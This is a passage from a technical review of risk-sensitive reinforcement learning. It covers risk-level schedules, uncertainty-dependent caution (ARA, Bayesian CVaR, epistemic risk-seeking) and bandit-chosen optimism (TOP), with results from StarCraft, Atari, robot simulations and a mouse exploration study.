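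These results depend on control over the training conditions. A simulator provides that control, and a company collecting driving data can at least choose which roads to drive and when. An agent learning in an environment that nobody controls would have only the risk schedule, and the schedule alone failed in the maze.

### Starting from risk-seeking

A risk-neutral agent takes its successes into account, but it may still avoid actions whose average return looks poor. Oh, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start with a risk-seeking agent. It draws quantile positions between 0.75 and 1, so it ranks actions by the average of their best quarter of returns. The lower edge of this range then slides to 0, which makes the agent neutral. For a cautious final policy, the upper edge next slides from 1 to 0.25, which gives CVaR at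 α = 0.25. After these changes, the range stays fixed for the rest of training.

Oh and colleagues tested this on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the video game *StarCraft II*. Each unit on the learning side is a separate agent that sees only part of the battlefield. The table gives final win rates in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Scenario | Neutral, fixed | Neutral, scheduled | α = 0.25, fixed | α = 0.25, scheduled |
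|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (easy) | 95.1 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 98.8 |
| 3s5z (easy) | 82.2 | 84.9 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| 5m vs 6m (hard) | 60.7 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 79.2 |
| 3s vs 5z (hard) | 42.2 | 60.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| corridor (super hard) | 53.3 | 66.2 | 12.2 | 32.0 |
| 6h vs 8z (super hard) | 23.5 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| MMM2 (super hard) | 4.4 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 60.7 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z (super hard) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 8.6 |

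The schedule raised the win rate in 13 of the 16 comparisons. It made little difference in the easy battles and a very large difference in MMM2. It didn't help cautious agents in 3s vs 5z, where they won no battles with or without it. Winning there requires retreating while shooting, and Oh and colleagues found that cautious agents tend to attack instead. Starting out risk-seeking can't make up for a final risk level that doesn't suit the task. Agents that stayed risk-seeking throughout failed in every scenario.

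Oh and colleagues kept the bold phase short, with schedules of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 steps in training runs of 8 million, so the risk level changed during at most about 0.6% of each run. If the gains are real, the first data an agent collects can affect its results long afterwards. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because the scheduled agents had a setting to adjust that the fixed ones lacked. In 3s5z, longer schedules gave lower win rates, which Oh and colleagues attribute to agents that keep exploring when they should be settling on a policy.

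### Why teams benefit

A follow-up study, *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2023), shows why a risk-seeking start might suit teams. In its Predator & Prey task, eight agents hunt eight prey on a grid. Two agents that catch a prey together earn 10 points, and an agent that catches one alone loses 2.

Suppose a partner turns up with probability p. An attempt is worth 12p − 2 on average, so a risk-neutral agent prefers to do nothing when p is below 1/6. At p = 0.1, an attempt is worth −0.8. An agent that looks only at the best quarter of returns values the same attempt at 2.8, because that quarter contains all of the joint catches. It keeps trying, and if its teammates are equally optimistic, partners turn up more often. Once p rises above 1/6, hunting is worthwhile for a risk-neutral agent too, and the team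 can give up its optimism without losing what it learned.

The experiments fit this account. Agents that stayed risk-neutral learned to avoid the penalty but did not learn to hunt together. When the grid also contained hares worth 1 point each, they caught only hares. Agents that followed a risk schedule lost points early on and then learned to catch the prey. Agents that stayed risk-seeking had mixed results, sometimes worse than those of the risk-neutral agents.

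Oh and colleagues also tried longer schedules, of up to a million steps, in StarCraft. Slower decay again lowered the win rate in the easy 3s5z scenario, but raised it in MMM2 and 6h vs 8z. How slow is too slow therefore depends on how much exploration a task needs, which the designer may not know beforehand. In single-agent tests on two Atari games, the method explored well early in *Venture* but didn't solve *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewards in that game are extremely rare, and an agent that has never received one has no good returns to be optimistic about.

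An earlier team method, from Lyu and Amato's (2018) *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also becomes less bold over time. Its agents start optimistic and move to neutral as their rate of random actions falls to zero. The link to random actions makes sense because a good action can fail when a teammate acts at random. If eight agents each act at random 5% of the time, at least one of them does so in 34% of steps. An agent that gave these failures full weight would underrate actions that need cooperation. But optimism also makes it harder to tell a lucky reward from successful teamwork, so Lyu and Amato reduce it as teammates act less randomly.

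The benefit doesn't carry over to every algorithm. *RiskQ* (2023) presents another method for teams of risk-sensitive agents and reports a test with Lyu and Amato's schedule added. One version moved Wang's parameter from 0.75 to −0.75, and another moved the quantile used to rank actions from 0.8 to 0.1. Both did slightly worse than RiskQ alone in the battles MMM2 and 3s vs 5z. Oh and colleagues had their largest gain in MMM2, so a risk-seeking start may help most when the underlying algorithm explores poorly.

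### Return spread and ignorance

A designer can also keep the agent's objective neutral and add a temporary bonus for uncertain actions. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, choose the action with the highest

average return + c_t · σ₊, where c_t = c · √(log t / t)

Here t is the training step and σ₊ measures how far the upper half of the return distribution extends above the median. For the risky action that gives a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, the median and every quantile above it are 10, so σ₊ is zero. Swapping the two probabilities raises σ₊ to about 4.5. Both actions have a standard deviation of 6, but only the second can return much more than its median.

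In the Atari experiments c was 50, so the multiplier c_t was about 10.7 at step 100, 1.5 at step 10,000 and 0.06 at the end of training, after 10 million steps. The multiplier has to shrink because the spread of returns reflects both chance and the agent's ignorance. If an agent has tried an action 10,000 times and its payoffs have a standard deviation of 5, the agent knows the average to within about 0.05. The spread is still 5, so a constant multiplier would keep giving the agent a bonus for choosing an action whose average payoff it already knows well.

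Mavrin and colleagues demonstrated this with a ten-armed bandit. The best arm's rewards had a standard deviation of 1, and those of the other nine had a standard deviation of 5. With a constant bonus of one standard deviation, the agent would prefer the best arm only if its average reward was more than 4 points above the others, but the arms' averages were drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of only 1. The constant bonus therefore drew the agent to the noisy arms, and the decaying bonus did far better.

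Spread can also be too small when the agent knows very little, so an action that has given a reward of 10 on each of its first three tries may get no bonus. Spread is a better guide to what the agent has yet to learn when the environment is deterministic. As Mavrin and colleagues point out, any spread in the estimate then comes from incomplete learning and disappears as the estimate improves. In other environments, spread also comes from randomness in the environment. The decay schedule doesn't separate the two sources, so it reduces the weight on both at a rate suited to incomplete learning.

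On 49 Atari games, the decaying bonus raised cumulative reward by 483% on average over the same agent with ordinary random exploration. That average includes a very large gain in *Venture*, so it is more informative that the bonus outperformed random exploration in 12 of the 14 hard games. Holding the multiplier constant badly reduced performance in *Venture*. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) kept the decaying bonus and improved exploration by estimating the variance more accurately.

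Cho, Han and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pitfall of Optimism* that using variance in this way can bias the data towards noisy actions and slow or prevent convergence. Their agent chooses actions under a randomly drawn risk criterion while still learning a risk-neutral objective. It may favour an action's upside at one moment and avoid its downside at another, so it has no lasting preference for noise. The range of criteria shrinks during training until the agent chooses actions risk-neutrally. They prove that the method converges to the optimal return, and report that it outperformed other distributional algorithms in several environments, including a set of 55 Atari games.

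### Starting cautiously

Wu and colleagues argue for the opposite order. They say an agent should be most cautious at the start, when it knows least, and can take more risk as it learns. Their example is the pole-balancing task in which α rose from 0.1 to 0.9 and fell back to 0.1. This hand-made schedule beat every other setting they compared, including the fixed risk levels.

The result is limited evidence for a cautious start, since it comes from one simple task and a schedule with three parts. The task also favours caution because the agent earns reward for keeping the pole up, so avoiding failure is nearly the same as scoring well. The task's physics are deterministic, so much of the spread in the agent's early estimates probably reflects ignorance, and a low α makes the agent avoid actions it is unsure about. Avoiding them does little harm when they wouldn't lead to a better policy.

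Markowitz and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, also found that caution can help exploration. They trained agents in six simulated robot tasks from OpenAI's Safety Gym, using objectives that gave extra weight to poor episodes. Moderate pessimism improved exploration. When there was no limit on safety costs, it also lowered those costs and raised total reward. The extra weight affects what the agent learns from, and may push it to change behaviour that isn't working. Because the pessimism is moderate, good episodes can still influence the policy, unlike in CVaR training at α = 0.05.

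Whether risk aversion should rise or fall during training depends on how harmful failures are during training and whether the agent has to take risks to reach a good policy. Suppose an agent has 1,000 episodes and needs 20 tries to find out whether a risky route works. The route has a 50% chance of working, and if it does, it earns 0.2 more per episode than the safe one. Exploring at once gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.2 × 980 = 98, before subtracting losses from the tries. Waiting for 300 episodes reduces that to 68.

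If each try loses the agent 1 point whenever it happens, exploring at once is worth 78 points and waiting is worth 48. A bold start is better because the agent has longer to use what it finds. Now suppose each try loses 6 points for a beginner and 2 for an agent that has practised on the safe route. Exploring at once then loses 22 points and waiting gains 28. A cautious start is better here because practice makes failure less harmful, as it might for a driver who learns to brake before learning to overtake. If each try still lost 6 points after practice, waiting would lose 52, more than exploring at once, and the agent should stay on the safe route for good.

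Predator & Prey is close to the first case, since agents lose 2 points for a failed attempt and risk-neutral agents never find the cooperative policy. Pole balancing has no such policy to discover. All of these experiments ran in simulators, where failures during training do no lasting damage. They show that taking more risk early in training can lead to a better final policy, but they give little evidence on whether the improvement would justify the damage from failures outside a simulator.

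### Why the last phase must be constant

A schedule has to settle on a final risk level before training ends, whether it raises or lowers risk aversion, because the policy gradient learner follows a slightly different objective at every step while α′ changes. In the maze, CeSoR trains on its actual objective, CVaR at α = 0.05, only during the last 50 steps. Greenberg and colleagues' convergence proof relies on this final phase, because the bias that the schedule adds to the gradient disappears only when α′ reaches α. The proof also assumes that returns vary continuously, which isn't true in the maze, where many failed episodes return exactly −32.

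For agents that learn return distributions, Oh and colleagues' 2023 study gives a bound on how far learning lags behind the schedule. For each risk level there is a distribution that the agent would eventually learn if the level stayed there. Each update reduces the distance to that distribution by the discount factor γ, but the schedule then moves it. If it moves by at most δ per update, the remaining distance settles at no more than

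δ · γ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the agent can be up to 99δ behind. A slower schedule makes δ smaller, and a constant phase makes it zero. During a constant phase, the remaining gap shrinks by 1% with each update and falls to a hundredth of its size after about 460 updates. Each of these idealised updates covers every state and action at once, so a network learning from samples would need many more. The bound also assumes that each update brings any two estimates closer together, which isn't guaranteed while the agent's preferred actions are still changing.

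Oh and colleagues' 2022 schedules easily meet this requirement because they spend more than 99% of training at the final level. The pole-balancing schedule has no constant phase, so its agent reaches α = 0.1 for the second time only as training ends. Its good score doesn't show that it had learned the best policy for that level.

A constant final phase suits a task that doesn't change. If the agent meets a new situation after the schedule ends, it uses the same risk level as in familiar ones. Mavrin and colleagues' bonus has a similar limitation, because its multiplier depends on the number of training steps so far and not on how often the agent has seen a state. At step 5 million the multiplier is about 0.09, less than a hundredth of its value at step 100, even for a state the agent has just reached for the first time. Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of Oh and colleagues' schedules,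 which lower the risk level at a set rate regardless of the agent's situation.

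## Caution that depends on what the agent does not yet know

At any given time, a risk schedule makes the agent equally cautious in familiar and unfamiliar states. The agent's caution can instead depend on an estimate of how much it knows about its current situation.

### A risk level set by unfamiliarity

Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method of this kind, called ARA. It uses two extra neural networks that take the state as input. One has random weights that never change, so its output for each state is arbitrary but fixed. The other, the predictor, learns to reproduce that output on the states the agent visits. The squared difference between the two outputs, u, is therefore small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones. ARA sets the risk level to

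α = exp(−u)

which is 1 at u = 0, 0.37 at u = 1 and 0.14 at u = 2. Because ARA divides u by its running average, a state of average unfamiliarity gets an α of 0.37.

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe return of 5 and a risky action, and switches at α = 0.4. An agent using ARA takes the risk there in states where u is below 0.92. As with a fixed α, the caution helps the agent avoid the loss only if its estimated return distribution already includes that loss. Because u depends only on the state, ARA adds no extra caution for an untried action in a familiar state.

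Schubert and colleagues also treat unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. Their agent loses reward when it fails, so it learns to avoid failure states and sees them less often. But a harmless state that is hard to reach will also be unfamiliar.

They first argue against fixed risk levels using a small grid world in which the agent has to get past lava while wind sometimes turns it. They calculated the best values for a light south wind, which turns the agent 25% of the time. They then tested CVaR levels in steps of 0.1 on that wind and three others, with 100 episodes for each policy.

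| Wind | Failure rate at the best level | Average over levels | Failure rate at the worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light south (used for the values) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 34% | 44% | 49% |

The best level was 0.5 in the strong south wind, 0.1 in one of the other two winds and 0.9 in the other, though the paper's table and text disagree about which was which. Schubert and colleagues conclude that users couldn't easily pick the right level even in such a simple task. The evidence for this is weak, because results over 100 episodes vary a lot by chance. If ten levels all had a true failure rate of 44%, the best and worst observed failure rates would typically differ by about 15 percentage points, as they did in the light east wind.

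### ARA on walking robots

The results with simulated robots are more convincing. Schubert and colleagues added ARA to an agent that learns return distributions, and compared it with a neutral version and with versions that fixed α at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, averaging over five runs. In one test, the robot's friction and mass changed by up to 20% from episode to episode. On the Ant robot, ARA's final return was at least 14% higher than any other agent's, while a fixed α of 0.75 reached only about 60% of ARA's return. On the Hopper robot, 0.75 was among the best settings, and ARA roughly matched it. ARA did at least about as well as the best fixed α on both robots, even though the best value differed between them.

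In another task, a two-legged robot walks over terrain that changes every episode. It earns up to 300 points for distance and loses 100 for falling. ARA had the lowest failure rate throughout training. Its rate was eventually a quarter of the neutral agent's and a seventh of the rate for agents with fixed caution. By then, these agents were therefore falling more often than the neutral one.

The fixed levels of 0.5 and 0.75 both had higher returns than ARA in this task, though all the agents were fairly close. A robot can avoid falling by making less progress, which may explain part of the difference. ARA's average α fell early in training as the robot reached new states, rose slowly as it learned to walk, and levelled off when it met new obstacles.

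Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that ARA can hinder exploration. When the Ant robot's friction and mass stayed constant, performance varied widely between runs, and the worse runs had lower values of α. The runs diverged at around step 150,000, when the successful agent learned to walk and began to reach new areas. Schubert and colleagues compare this to the exploration problem that agents with a fixed α of 0.25 have, and don't expect a changing risk level to solve it completely. In a walking task that was easier but required more exploration, ARA earned about 23% more than the fixed 0.25 agent but closed less than a third of the gap between that agent and the risk-neutral one.

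Unlike a fixed α, ARA's α rises in a region as the agent becomes familiar with it, so the agent may become bold enough to move on to states it hasn't seen. How well this works depends on how quickly the agent becomes familiar with a region, and an environment that kept producing new states could keep α low indefinitely.

The formula for α matters too. When Schubert and colleagues replaced exp(−u) with 1 − u or 1 − u², the Ant robot with changing dynamics hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps. They credit the exponential with reacting strongly to small errors, but exp(−u) is never lower than 1 − u, so it is never more cautious. The alternatives may have failed because they made the agent too cautious, since both reach zero at u = 1, which is only average unfamiliarity.

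### Caution that fades while α stays fixed

An agent can also become less cautious as it learns without any change in α, if it applies CVaR to its own beliefs. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that keeps a probability distribution over possible models of its environment. It evaluates an action by its average return under each model, then averages over the worst fraction α of models. With more data, the plausible models agree more closely, so the worst of them predict returns nearer to the average. (Wang and Zhou number their risk levels the other way round, so their 0.9 is 0.1 here.)

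They prove that the resulting underestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. For a single action with many observations,

value ≈ average return − (φ(z)/α) · σ/√N

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result, z is the α-quantile of the standard normal curve, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. At α = 0.1 the factor φ(z)/α is about 1.75.

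In the earlier bandit example, the safe arm is worth 0.5 and the unknown arm wins 1 point with probability 0.7. If 70% of the unknown arm's tries win, the penalty at α = 0.1 is about 0.25 after 10 tries, so the agent values that arm at about 0.45 and prefers the safe one. After 100 tries, the penalty is about 0.08 and the value is about 0.62, so the agent prefers the unknown arm.

The agent still has to make those tries. The proof assumes that the number of observations of the policy's own actions keeps growing in proportion to the total, and an arm that the agent avoids gets no observations. With a uniform prior, the untried arm has a value of only 0.05 at α = 0.1, so an agent that always acted on this value would never choose it.

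Wang and Zhou recognise that such an agent would explore too little, so their algorithm estimates CVaR from a small random sample of about 1/α models. When 1/α is a whole number, the estimate is the lowest value in the sample. At α = 1 the algorithm draws a single model, which gives Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. In the bandit, the agent tries the unknown arm whenever the win probability is above 0.5 in every sampled model.

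| Risk level α | Models drawn | Chance of trying the unknown arm | Average wait for the first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 choices |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 4 choices |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.1% | 32 choices |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 choices |

The sampling prevents permanent avoidance, but a very cautious agent may wait a long time before it learns anything about the arm.

Wang and Zhou's experiment with a ten-armed bandit shows a similar drawback. They measured regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. Agents with α = 0.5 and 0.2 had less regret than Thompson sampling. Strong caution helped the agent with α = 0.1 while data were scarce, and it had the least regret after about 50,000 rounds. Its caution then slowed it down, and it had the most regret after 200,000. For tasks with many steps, Wang and Zhou obtained a limit on regret only after adding an exploration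 bonus, which makes the agent more optimistic about what it doesn't know.

### Brave and timid mice

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) uses a related model to explain how mice explore. The data come from an experiment by Akiti and colleagues in which 26 mice moved freely around a familiar arena with a new object near one corner. The object was harmless and offered no reward.

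All the mice first approached cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice later switched to a confident approach with the tail exposed, visited intensively for a while and then visited less. Five "intermediate" mice also switched, but didn't reduce their visits afterwards. Nine "timid" mice never switched.

In the model, a mouse weighs its curiosity about the object against the risk of being detected by a predator. It believes this risk rises the longer it stays, and each visit without a predator lowers its estimate. Its curiosity falls while it is at the object and recovers while it is away. The mouse evaluates its options with a dynamic CVaR whose α never changes.

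The fitted α was generally higher for brave mice than for timid ones. Brave mice also started with less fear of long visits and held their beliefs less firmly. Both groups expected a similar chance of detection on the shortest visits, averaging 0.22 for brave mice and 0.28 for timid ones.

The more firmly a mouse holds its belief about the chance of detection, the more slowly its caution fades over safe visits. Suppose two mice both put the chance at 0.25, but one holds this belief as if it had seen 1 detection in 4 visits and the other as if it had seen 25 in 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate is 1/14, or 0.07, and the second's is 25/110, or 0.23.

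Timid mice in the model lose their curiosity before their fear has faded, so they visit the object rarely and briefly and gather little evidence that it is safe. Shen and Dayan call this "self-censoring". Their model predicts that even these mice would eventually approach with confidence, but the experiment ended too soon to check. The model also predicts that the mice would become confident sooner if they were forced to spend time near the object.

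The fits don't establish that the mice differ in risk aversion. Shen and Dayan reproduced the behaviour equally well with α = 1 for every mouse when they let prior beliefs about danger vary, but they couldn't reproduce it by varying α alone. A separate group of mice that already knew the object had a higher fitted α than the brave mice that didn't, which is surprising if α is a stable trait. The fitted α may partly reflect what a mouse believes about the object.

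One reviewer of Shen and Dayan's paper noted that a pessimistic prior should lose its influence with experience while a low α should not, but that these data can't distinguish the two effects. Another regarded the model's account of what happens inside the mice as only a hypothesis, because many explanations could fit behaviour in such a simple experiment. A third doubted that a few phases could summarise behaviour in more complex environments. The study therefore shows that fixed settings can produce changing caution, but it does not establish which setting made a particular mouse timid.

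### Seeking out the unknown

Other researchers have used random network distillation, ARA's measure of unfamiliarity, to encourage exploration where rewards are rare. The same number u can therefore make a state more or less attractive to an agent.

O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, develops an agent that values its own ignorance. If X is the agent's uncertain belief about an action's average return, the agent values the action at

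τ · log E[exp(X/τ)]

This is the entropic measure with k = −1/τ, applied to the agent's belief about the average return instead of to the returns themselves. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², the value is μ + σ²/(2τ), so it rises with uncertainty, and rises faster when τ is smaller. O'Donoghue cites *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) as earlier work that combines expected return and epistemic uncertainty in one value through a utility function.

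The algorithm also chooses τ. The agent's objective includes the bonus σ²/(2τ) and a reward for random choices, which is τ times the policy's entropy. The bonus is large when τ is very small, and the reward for randomness is large when τ is very large. The algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the objective and τ to minimise it. O'Donoghue proves that the solution limits the agent's expected regret.

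In the bandit, if σ² is the variance of the agent's belief about the unknown arm, the solution before any tries is τ ≈ 0.22. This makes the arm worth 0.69, and the agent chooses it with probability 0.70. After one loss, the solution falls to τ ≈ 0.15, and the agent still chooses the arm with probability 0.54. A neutral agent that always takes the arm with the better estimate would never choose it again after that loss. The bonus depends on the agent's beliefs, so it shrinks as they become more certain and needs no schedule.

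O'Donoghue reports that the method outperformed other exploration methods on DeepSea, a test designed to be hard to explore, and improved results on Atari games. But the method needs an estimate of σ from elsewhere, and O'Donoghue describes accurate uncertainty estimates from deep neural networks as a "holy grail" of the field.

### Opposite attitudes to chance and ignorance

An agent could combine this optimism about what it does not yet know with caution about chance. The argument for treating the two differently is that an agent can reduce its ignorance and then act on what it learns.

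Suppose an agent will make 100 choices and can always take a safe payoff of 5. It can also choose a coin action, which pays 10 or 0 with equal probability each time, or a mystery action, which pays a fixed amount that the agent thinks is equally likely to be 10 or 0. On the first try, both actions have an average payoff of 5 and the same spread. Over 100 choices, the coin action has an expected total of 500, the same as the safe payoff. The mystery action has an expected total of 747.5, because after one try the agent either keeps collecting 10 or switches to the safe payoff.

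*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) provides a framework with two risk measures. The inner one deals with randomness under a given model, and the outer one with uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 10 or −10, and the agent thinks the probability of a loss is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. With an inner α of 0.25, the action is worth 6 under the 0.05 model and −2 under the 0.15 model. The safe action is still worth 5.

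| Attitude to ignorance | Value of the risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (worse half of the models) | −2 | safe |
| Neutral (average of the models) | 2 | safe |
| Optimistic (better half of the models) | 6 | risky |

Only the optimistic agent tries the risky action. If the probability of a loss turns out to be 0.05, the agent has found a policy that is better by its own cautious standard. If it is 0.15, the agent can return to the safe action once it has enough evidence. That could take a while, since 50 tries would produce an average of 2.5 losses at a probability of 0.05 and 7.5 at 0.15. The agent has to accept some losses of 10 to find out which probability is right.

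Han and colleagues use both measures for caution. Their theory requires each measure to be coherent, and an average over the better half of the models is not coherent, so their proofs don't cover the optimistic agent.

The combination also depends on the agent being able to tell chance from ignorance. An agent that sees only the total spread has to treat the coin action and the mystery action alike. A bonus for spread draws it to the coin, much as a constant bonus drew Mavrin and colleagues' agent to noisy arms. A penalty keeps it away from the mystery action. If the agent attributes half of the variance to each source and gives the two standard deviations equal weight with opposite signs, the bonus and the penalty cancel. The agent then ranks actions by their averages, without the extra exploration or the caution.

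Random network distillation avoids part of this confusion because the predictor's target is a fixed function of the state, so random rewards don't increase u. But an agent can be familiar with a state without knowing what return each action there will bring. Disagreement within an ensemble of networks can measure ignorance about returns more directly, though it too is an estimate.

### When the unknown is dangerous

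An agent can separate chance from ignorance perfectly and still not know whether it could recover from a bad result. Suppose the mystery action is a trap if it yields 0, so that the agent gets nothing for the rest of its 100 choices. The action is now worth 500, the same as the safe one, because the agent can't switch actions after a bad result. If the trap did any further damage, the mystery action would be worse than the safe one.

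Optimism can hide this difference. The escapable version gives a total of 1,000 or 495, and the trap gives 1,000 or 0. If an agent scores each by its average total plus one standard deviation, both score 1,000. O'Donoghue's guarantees apply to tasks divided into episodes, where the agent starts afresh each time, so a mistake in one episode can't affect the next.

Wang and Zhou tested the effect of mistakes that take longer to recover from in Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. They varied the probability that an attempt to climb out of a hole succeeds, which the agent doesn't know at the start. When this probability was 0.1, so that escape took ten attempts on average, the best of the four risk levels they tested was α = 0.01. At a probability of 0.2 the best level was α = 0.1, and at 0.6 and 0.8 it was α = 0.2. When holes are easy to leave, falling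 into one may shorten the route, and it also teaches the agent how easy escape is.

At α = 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the cautious agents also had less regret than Thompson sampling. This is evidence against the idea that an agent should always seek out what it doesn't know, although Wang and Zhou didn't compare the cautious agents with one that is optimistic about the unknown. Choosing α is also a practical problem, because the best value depends on how hard it is to leave a hole, and the agent can learn that only by falling into one.

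An agent may also face dangers that its models don't include. Shen and Dayan suggest that risk-averse animals could do better than risk-neutral ones where such "unknown unknowns" exist, though they didn't test this. An agent whose caution depends only on how much its models disagree would become less cautious as they came to agree, even if they all left out the same danger. Shen and Dayan point out that a clever predator could exploit this by waiting until its prey's beliefs had settled.

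## Choosing the risk level from feedback during training

As in Frozen Lake, designers often have to set the risk level before they know which level suits the task. The agent can instead try several settings during training and favour the ones that seem to help. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP) evaluates each setting by the agent's return, while DRL-ORA, Wu and colleagues' method, uses how little the agent's value estimates change.

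### A bandit over degrees of optimism

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) presents TOP, a method for agents that control simulated robots. An actor network chooses the agent's actions and a critic network estimates their value. The actor learns to choose actions the critic rates highly, so it tends to choose ones whose value the critic overestimates. TD3, a standard algorithm, counters this by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Other researchers objected that this pessimism reduces exploration, because overestimates lead an agent to try actions it knows little about. Moskovitz and colleagues found that whether optimism or pessimism works better depends on the task. An optimistic agent did better on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and a pessimistic one did better on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

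TOP values an action at

average of the two critics + β · σ

where σ measures how far the critics disagree and β sets the degree of optimism. If the critics' estimates are 10 and 6, the average is 8 and σ is 2.83. The action is then worth 8 at β = 0 and 5.17 at β = −1. TD3's choice of the lower estimate corresponds to a β of about −0.71. TOP's main experiments used only 0 and −1, and Moskovitz and colleagues call 0 optimistic because the average of the critics still tends to be too high.

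This β sets how the agent responds to uncertainty from its own lack of knowledge, so it is not a risk level in the CVaR sense. TOP's critics learn whole return distributions, but the agent averages over them and so remains risk-neutral toward randomness in the returns.

TOP treats each value of β as an arm of a bandit and gives it a weight w. At the start of an episode it draws an arm with probability p proportional to exp(w), and it trains the actor and critics with that β until the episode ends. It then updates the weight of the chosen arm:

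w ← w + η · f/p

Here η is the step size and f is this episode's return minus the previous episode's return. Suppose two arms each have a weight of 0 and a probability of 0.5, η is 0.1, and the return rises by 4. The chosen arm's weight rises by 0.1 × 4/0.5 = 0.8, and its probability rises to about 0.69. If the agent draws the other arm next and the return falls by 4, that arm's weight drops by 0.1 × 4/0.31 = 1.29, and the first arm's probability rises to 0.89.

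Dividing by p compensates for an unlikely arm getting fewer updates. The previous return is already fixed when the agent draws an arm, so subtracting it favours neither arm. If one arm's returns are 4 points higher, the gap between the two weights grows by 0.4 per episode on average.

The update is very sensitive to the units of reward. HalfCheetah returns can exceed 13,000, so a change of 100 between episodes is small. But in the first update above, a rise of 100 would add 20 to the chosen arm's weight and leave the other arm with a probability of about two in a billion. The published rule includes no rescaling, so anyone who applies it has to rescale the returns or adjust the step size to suit the task.

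### Results on simulated robots

Moskovitz and colleagues tested TOP on seven tasks, with ten runs of a million steps each. The table gives average returns for five of them. It also separates TOP's two additions to TD3, which are the bandit and the critics that learn return distributions.

| Task | TD3 | With distributions only | With bandit only | TOP (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,445 | 5,899 |
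| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,458 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,560 | 4,832 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,096 | 6,336 |

The bandit improved both versions of TD3, by 1% to 44% without distributions and by 9% to 18% with them. But these comparisons don't isolate the benefit of adapting β. TD3's fixed β of about −0.71 isn't one of TOP's arms, so some of the gain could come from the arms being better values than −0.71.

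A more direct test compared TOP with agents that kept β at 0 (optimistic) or −1 (pessimistic) throughout. TOP matched the optimistic agent on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic one on Hopper. With the bandit choosing β, the designer therefore didn't need to know which setting suited each robot. It's less clear that changing β during a run beats the best constant value. According to an appendix to the paper, it did on Ant, but the figure cited there covers only HalfCheetah and Hopper.

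The bandit's choices also changed differently across tasks, so no single schedule fixed in advance could have matched them all. The choices became more optimistic over time on Humanoid and more pessimistic on Hopper. On Ant, they became more pessimistic until about halfway through training, then more optimistic.

In a second set of tasks, the agent learned from camera images. Moskovitz and colleagues revised the results for these tasks in 2022 after Tao Huang found an error in their training and evaluation setup. In the corrected results, TOP significantly improved on its base algorithm in five of six tasks. Compared with other leading methods, it had the best average in only one task after 100,000 steps, and the best or joint best in five after 500,000.

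### Gains that come later

The bandit credits each change in return to the β of the current episode. But β works by changing how the networks train, so much of its effect appears in later episodes, when the agent may be using the other arm. This is a particular problem for exploration, which often lowers the return at first and raises it later.

Suppose a bold episode returns 2 points less than a cautious one but teaches the agent something that adds 0.1 to every later episode. With 500 episodes left, one bold episode gains 48 points overall. The bandit counts the loss of 2 against the bold arm and credits the improvement to whichever arm it draws next. At η = 0.1, the bold arm's weight falls behind the cautious arm's by an average of 0.2 per episode. After ten episodes, the probability of drawing the bold arm falls to about 0.12.

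*Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports evidence of this weakness. It compares TOP's bandit with a method that estimates the critics' bias after every training step and uses the estimate to set the degree of pessimism. The bandit failed to find the moderate pessimism that would have benefited the Walker and Ant robots. The paper's explanation is that an immediate rise in return doesn't seem to accompany efficient learning in these tasks. The bandit also did worse than the bias-based method on three tasks from another benchmark, the DeepMind Control Suite.

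The bandit also receives feedback slowly. If episodes last 1,000 steps, it gets only 1,000 noisy signals in a run of a million steps. *Learning Pessimism* argues that such slow feedback limits how many degrees of pessimism the bandit can choose between. Moskovitz and colleagues list having to specify the values of β in advance as a limitation of their method.

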